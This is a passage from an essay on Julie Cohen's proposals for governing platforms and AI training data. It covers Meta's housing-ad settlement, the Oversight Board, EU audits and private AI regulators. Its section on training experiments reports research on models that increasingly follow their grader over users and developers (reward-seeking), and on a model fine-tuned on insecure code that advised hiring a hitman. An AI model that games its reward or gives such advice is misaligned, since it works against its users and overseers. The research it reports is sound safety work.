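When the parties agreed on the targets, the Justice Department said Meta would be under court oversight through June 27, 2026. But in April 2025, President Trump signed an order against disparate-impact liability, the doctrine under which a neutral practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order directs agencies to give such cases low priority. The order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, named the Fair Housing Act and gave agencies 90 days to evaluate existing consent judgments. It did not clearly cover the Meta settlement, because the complaint alleged both that the algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics and that their effects were unequal.

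The date set for oversight to end has now passed, and the limits on advertisers appear to still be in place. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for software developers updated in May 2026, bars housing advertisers in the United States from choosing an audience by gender, age or zip code, or from targeting an area with a radius of less than 15 miles. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a log that runs to November 5, lists no loosening of these rules. But the rules restrict what advertisers can choose, while the second settlement was about what Meta's software chooses. Meta's *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (2026) says that Advantage+ Audience, its automated targeting tool, stays on by default for housing campaigns unless the advertiser has narrowed the targeting.

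It is harder for an outsider to tell whether the Variance Reduction System still adjusts the bids. Meta never showed advertisers the adjustments. The last Guidehouse report on the Justice Department's case page dates from late 2024, and the department last updated the page in January 2025. Someone could find out by repeating the researchers' test, which needs only an ordinary advertising account and some money.

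Cohen's essay discusses only the first round of this bargaining, and the second went better than her account suggests. A decree changed how an algorithm treated people, and outsiders confirmed the change. But this happened largely under the conditions she had set. A statute and a court gave the government leverage, and published research had shown that removing data fields would not work. Cohen had also said that a real remedy would need a different kind of intervention in the design and the ability to audit it. Meta's regulators got the intervention but only part of the ability to audit it. The resulting decree controlled the number written into it and little else, and the job and credit ads show how much depended on a legal duty to meet that number.

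### Facebook's Oversight Board

In the response Cohen calls depression, scholars who have given up on public authority sound cheerful, praising whatever private arrangements have replaced it. In privacy compliance, for example, writers speak of "collaborative governance" although Cohen sees almost no collaboration in it. Her best-known example is the Facebook Oversight Board, a group of legal and human rights experts that the company set up to review some of its decisions about users' posts. Cohen writes that the Board hears very few cases, can recommend action only on the post under review, and is not asked to recommend wider changes to Facebook's policies. She adds that it has no authority over how Facebook amplifies posts or recommends groups.

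The Board's charter, which Facebook published in 2019, contradicts Cohen's claim that the Board cannot propose wider changes, though she is right that it cannot order them. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company unless carrying them out would break the law. The Board may also give guidance on content policy, either with a ruling or when the company asks, and the company must consider the guidance and respond publicly. The Board has used this power often. In December 2022, for example, it issued 32 recommendations on cross-check, a program that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Facebook removed them. Meta accepted many and rejected others.

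Her point about amplification holds up better. When the Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, it asked how the news feed had affected the visibility of his posts. Facebook declined to answer, though a court could have ordered it to. In May 2021 the Board upheld the suspension but held that the company could not make it indefinite, because its rules had no such penalty. The company then set a term of two years. Although the Board can correct how the company applies its rules, the company can still change them. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its fact-checking program in the United States. The Board criticized the haste of these changes that April.

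Cohen names Eric Goldman and Daphne Keller among the writers who think public control of online speech would make matters worse. Keller, a former lawyer at Google, argues that a platform facing liability for users' posts will remove lawful ones too, since it rarely faces consequences for wrongful removals. Goldman, a law professor, objects even to compulsory disclosure. In *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency* (2022), he argues that officials who can demand an explanation of editorial decisions can use that power to punish decisions they dislike. Cohen replies that people tend to assume, without proof, that the only alternative to private control is authoritarian control, and that this assumption is useful to technology companies. Her reply addresses the industry's talking point but not Keller's argument, which concerns ordinary liability law in democracies. The housing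 case is a better answer, because the government told Meta to even out who saw an ad without having to judge anyone's opinions. It is less helpful for hate speech or disinformation, where a regulator would have to decide what counts.

### Audits under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, is meant to supervise platforms without ruling on individual posts. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their systems create, including those from recommendation algorithms, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An independent firm must audit the companies every year. They must also offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual revenue.

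As with Guidehouse, the audited company pays the auditor, which is an obvious weakness. But the European auditor has a right to all the data relevant to its work, while Guidehouse had only the summaries. The law also lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data to study risks in the EU, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. American researchers have no comparable right, which is why Imana and colleagues had to buy ads for golf and hair products. But European researchers have met obstacles too. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get even public data, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

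Goldman's worry applies here because "risk" is a broad word and the Commission decides whether a company has done enough to address it. The act's list of risks includes effects on civic discourse and public health, which a heavy-handed regulator could use to pressure a platform over lawful speech. The American settlement gave the government much less discretion because the parties had agreed on a formula and a percentage. But those precise terms also let Meta comply while reaching fewer people, and an auditor checking only the formula would have found nothing wrong.

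## The institutions Cohen would build, with AI training data as an example

Cohen uses "acceptance", the last of the five stages of grief, to mean designing new legal institutions, not resigning oneself. She begins with five features of networked technology that courts and agencies handle badly.

Whoever controls a network's technical standards can shut out people who don't follow them, even though the network has no central ruler. An app developer who wants customers to log in through Facebook, for example, must install Facebook's software kit and accept its terms. Reidenberg described this power in 1998. Cohen adds that contract law, trade secrecy and intellectual property strengthen it, and that lawmakers need not treat any of these protections as fixed.

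Harm also spreads among connected people. Someone who uploads an address book to an app gives away their friends' phone numbers, and companies use data about some people to make predictions about others. A court that asks who injured whom, and who owed whom a duty, has trouble with harm this diffuse.

Systems trained on historical data reproduce past injustices, as Facebook's advertising tools did. Cohen wants policymakers to correct these systems and also learn from the patterns they reveal. If a lending model shows that people from certain neighborhoods rarely get credit, officials could treat that as evidence about their own housing and banking policies.

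Outsiders see these systems only through screens and reports somebody else designed. A customer who wants to cancel a subscription has to use a page the company may have built to hide the cancel button. An agency that reads a compliance dashboard sees the figures the company chose to show.

A ranking system can also show millions of people a false rumor that a person might tell to ten friends. Liability law tends to depend on whether a company was neutral or at fault, and a company whose system promotes whatever holds attention fits neither description.

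### Whether the result would still be law

The legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt argues that law as people know it is a product of print. A printed statute is the same for every reader and changes slowly, so people have time to learn it, argue about it and contest how officials apply it. Software that adapts to each user and changes overnight does not give them that time.

Cohen concedes that if Hildebrandt is right, nobody can rebuild the rule of law for digital systems. But she thinks that Hildebrandt's criteria, such as generality and stability, developed alongside courts and favor them. Their purpose is to hold power to account and restrain its systematic abuse, and other organizations might do this by other methods. She suggests learning from information security and quality assurance.

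Cohen also warns against courts in name only. Authoritarian governments set up courts and appoint judges, then withhold the authority that judges need. She thinks the designers of Facebook's Oversight Board could have learned from this history. She would judge a new institution by whether it tempers arbitrary power, and she wants people to keep applying this test because the powerful find ways around each restraint.

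Power can be unjust without being arbitrary. For example, a town can publish its zoning rules, apply them consistently and still keep poor families away from its best schools. Cohen therefore draws on Paul Gowder's book *The Rule of Law in the Real World* (2016). Gowder makes equality a criterion of the rule of law and requires institutions to counteract the hoarding of privileges. Online, she argues, people with more data and computing power will always exploit what others don't know, so justice may require "leveling interventions."

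The philosopher Joseph Raz, by contrast, argued in 1977 that equality and justice are virtues of a legal system separate from the rule of law, so a state can have the rule of law without them. People expect every government to respect the rule of law, whoever wins the election, but they usually expect voters to decide how much equality to pursue. Cohen's definition would take part of that decision away from voters, and she does not say how much.

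### From the essay to the Governance Stack

The 2021 essay identifies problems and criteria but does not design any agencies. Cohen and several colleagues have since designed some in Georgetown Law's *Redesigning the Governance Stack Project*, which has published six papers on rebuilding the institutions that govern technology.

*Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024) begins with what an agency can see. An agency can feed test inputs to a system and observe the outputs, much like the researchers who bought Facebook ads for golf. To find out why the results are skewed, it can demand the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the records of versions that the company tested and dropped. For a voting machine or a power grid, it could demand everything needed to rerun the system exactly. This could require a lot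 of storage and computing, and might rule out some engineering methods.

A company could not use its failure to study a problem as an excuse, because the agency could order a study. A new federal board would advise other agencies and supervise the most important platforms on site, and a second board would oversee private auditors. Such powers would have helped in Meta's housing case, where the auditor had only the company's summaries.

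In *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) discuss possible rules, some of which would restrict how data moves. An agency might require companies to keep location data on a user's phone, replace endless scrolling with page breaks, or limit how often people can forward a message. A forwarding limit slows a rumor without anyone having to decide whether it is true, so Cohen and colleagues expect such a limit to survive free speech challenges better than a rule about content. An agency could also regulate the software kits that platforms give to developers, which would change many apps at once.

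For systems that resist explanation, including many AI models, they propose continuous adversarial testing. A company would notify the regulator before launching or significantly changing a system, and government experts and approved outside researchers would try to make it fail. These testers would test the system again as people found new uses for it, and passing would not count as a seal of approval.

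In a "policy sandbox," an agency would test a rule, whereas an ordinary regulatory sandbox relaxes rules so that companies can test products. The agency might limit each message to five forwards, measure how far false messages still travel, and then raise or lower the limit. For the most dangerous systems, Congress could require a license before release, as it does for new drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors.

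Policy sandboxes raise Hildebrandt's concern again, because a number that officials can keep changing is not a stable rule. It may protect people from a company while leaving them exposed to the officials. Cohen and colleagues answer that Congress must authorize the experiments in advance, agencies must document them, inspectors general must be able to reconstruct them, and people must be able to challenge them in court. These safeguards are sensible, but most come from the older legal system. The sandboxes would still depend on courts, even though the project's 2026 paper on legitimacy, as Georgetown Law summarizes it, calls the court-centered model of accountability "no longer fit for purpose."

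### How platform data shapes AI models

Cohen's 2026 article *Public Utility for What?* applies this thinking to the data that companies use to train generative AI. Regulators have concentrated on models and their uses, and she wants them to look at the data too. She calls a very large dataset a *datastructure* when other activities come to depend on it and on the arrangements for collecting and exchanging its contents. Whoever controls mapping data, for example, can redirect traffic across a whole city rather than on a single road. She argues that as people use AI to search, write and make pictures, whoever controls the training data gains similar power.

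Cohen's account begins with advertising. Platforms record what holds people's attention and show them more of it, which encourages people to post similar things. Advertisers and paid influencers add promotional material, and networks of fake accounts add propaganda. AI companies then collect much of this material in bulk to train models, which learn the patterns in it. She expects the patterns that platforms have multiplied to have the most influence, so that models learn the persuasive and provocative styles common online along with facts.

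She connects this with two faults, which she calls "simulation" and "sociopathy". Simulation is made-up information that a model presents as fact. She avoids the usual word, hallucination, because it implies that models can see. Sociopathy is amoral or antisocial output, such as an AI-generated scene of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants flying a plane into the twin towers. Her explanation fits sociopathy better, because she also attributes invented answers to training that rewards a confident tone, and a company could train a model that way regardless of the data it started with.

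Developers usually try to correct such faults through alignment, further training that brings a model's behavior closer to the values they intend. Cohen compares this to removing bad posts while leaving a platform's ranking system in place. She says developers work hard to train the garbage out of a model but pay too little attention to "how the garbage got there in the first place." She accepts that alignment is important but does not think it should be central.

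Cohen would restrict three kinds of data at the source: behavioral data about what engages users, data from paid promotion, and data from coordinated networks of fake accounts. Her model is the regulation of chemicals that are hazardous in any amount, which begins at the point of manufacture. She would also require companies to disclose where their data came from and how they structured it, and would have regulators supervise training on AI-generated data. Public utility regulation, which some scholars favor for AI, would not control training data in this way. It gives customers access to electricity at a fair price but mostly lets the utility choose between coal and wind, so environmental law had to address the pollution from coal.

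The comparison with chemicals has limits because a toxic molecule is toxic wherever it is found, while a post with a million views may be a hoax or a hurricane warning. Cohen also writes that China's efforts to steer developers toward approved datasets can make censorship harder, because models that have not seen the full range of expression on an open internet can fail to recognize the content that censors want them to block. For the same reason, a model trained without propaganda might be bad at spotting it, but Cohen does not apply this point to her own list.

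### Evidence from training experiments

Cohen infers her account from the way platforms work, since leading developers keep the details of their datasets secret. Researchers have tested parts of it on smaller models. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave four models extra training on posts from X. They compared the effects of short, popular posts with those of longer posts with little engagement. As the share of short, popular posts rose from zero to 100 percent, one model's score on a science reasoning test fell from 74.9 to 57.2 percent. The models also did worse on safety tests, and later training on clean data only partly reversed these declines.

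This is the best evidence for Cohen's view, because a post's popularity predicted the damage better than its length did. But the researchers did the extra training only on posts from X, while commercial developers mix social media with books, code and much else.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues changed the data at an earlier stage. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI behaves. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent, and part of the effect remained after later training. So the original data matters, as Cohen says. But the helpful documents were synthetic, a kind of data she distrusts, and they worked because of their content, which she wants to keep separate from data quality.

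Removing bad data can also backfire. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues mixed posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, into the training data of a small model. Its raw output became more toxic, but the researchers could then suppress the toxicity with less harm to the model's other abilities than if they had left the posts out.

Some faults arise during later training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one such run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers favored another. Later versions followed the grader more often. Because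 the versions came from the same run, differences in the text used for initial training cannot explain why the tendency grew.

In another example, from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code, and it began advising users who were unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman. The fine-tuning brought out advice that the original data alone had not, although Cohen could reply that the model must have learned about hitmen from that data.

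Rules about training data could therefore prevent some faults but not others. The adversarial testing that Cohen and her colleagues proposed in 2025 looks more useful, because testers can find a fault without knowing which stage of training produced it.

### Authority, capacity and a private alternative

Agencies could not adopt most of this program under present law. Federal rules took about four years to write, on average, in the cases that a 2009 government study examined. In 2020 a federal appeals court threw out a Securities and Exchange Commission experiment that would have tested different fee structures. Cohen and colleagues want Congress to overrule such decisions and expressly permit agencies to experiment. Congress would have to word the statute clearly, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

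Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* that the agencies are weak. Congress underfunds them, so their staff settle cases and avoid complicated ones. The Federal Trade Commission generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. The second Trump administration has "essentially dismantled" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Cohen and colleagues would hold executives, managers and investors personally responsible for violations, and let several agencies enforce the same law so that one weak agency could not block enforcement. But they say the government must first rebuild the agencies, and their proposals cannot produce the political support for that.

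Licensing could also protect the companies it is meant to control. A large company can pay its lawyers while it waits for a decision, but a start-up may run out of money. Cohen and colleagues concede that licensing can be very slow and that industry can capture regulatory processes. Their plan for overseeing experiments on users would place heavier duties on larger systems. The data restrictions have the same problem. Cohen expects her documentation and data rules to act as "taxes of sorts," but says that the leading developers can easily afford their power bills, so they could presumably afford these taxes too. These developers have already trained models on the data she would restrict, so a ban on future use would leave them with those models while denying the data to newcomers.

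Hadfield also thinks that governments know too little about AI, but she would bring in private regulators. She developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make building a biological weapon easier than existing tools do. It would license several private regulators, and each AI developer would have to hire one. That regulator would work out the technical requirements and test its clients' models. If its methods failed to achieve the government's outcome, it could lose its license and therefore all its clients.

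Hadfield expects competition to attract investment in testing methods that governments could not develop, since the companies that build advanced models have most of the knowledge about them. Her closest precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. But it has no competitors, so it is not evidence of what happens when companies choose their own regulator, and they would have a reason to choose a lenient one. Hadfield accepts that private regulators would want to please their clients but relies on the threat of losing their license to keep them strict.

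Both plans start with disclosure. In 2023, Hadfield and two co-authors proposed that developers register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose the models' size, training data, test results and known risks. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could stop sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Cohen also wants compulsory disclosure of training data, and a register would be useful to either kind of regulator.

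They disagree about who should regulate. Cohen and colleagues complain that private compliance firms have their own incentives and often reduce the law to a checklist, and they would forbid agencies to hand policy experiments to private vendors. Meta's housing settlement partly supports each side, since its numerical target made ad delivery fairer but left other problems unchecked.

Biological weapons are a harder case, because a government cannot wait for an attack to learn whether a private regulator's tests were good enough. It would have to judge the tests themselves, which requires much of the expertise that Hadfield says governments lack. She expects this to be easier than regulating AI developers directly, but acknowledges that her model "rests entirely" on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators.
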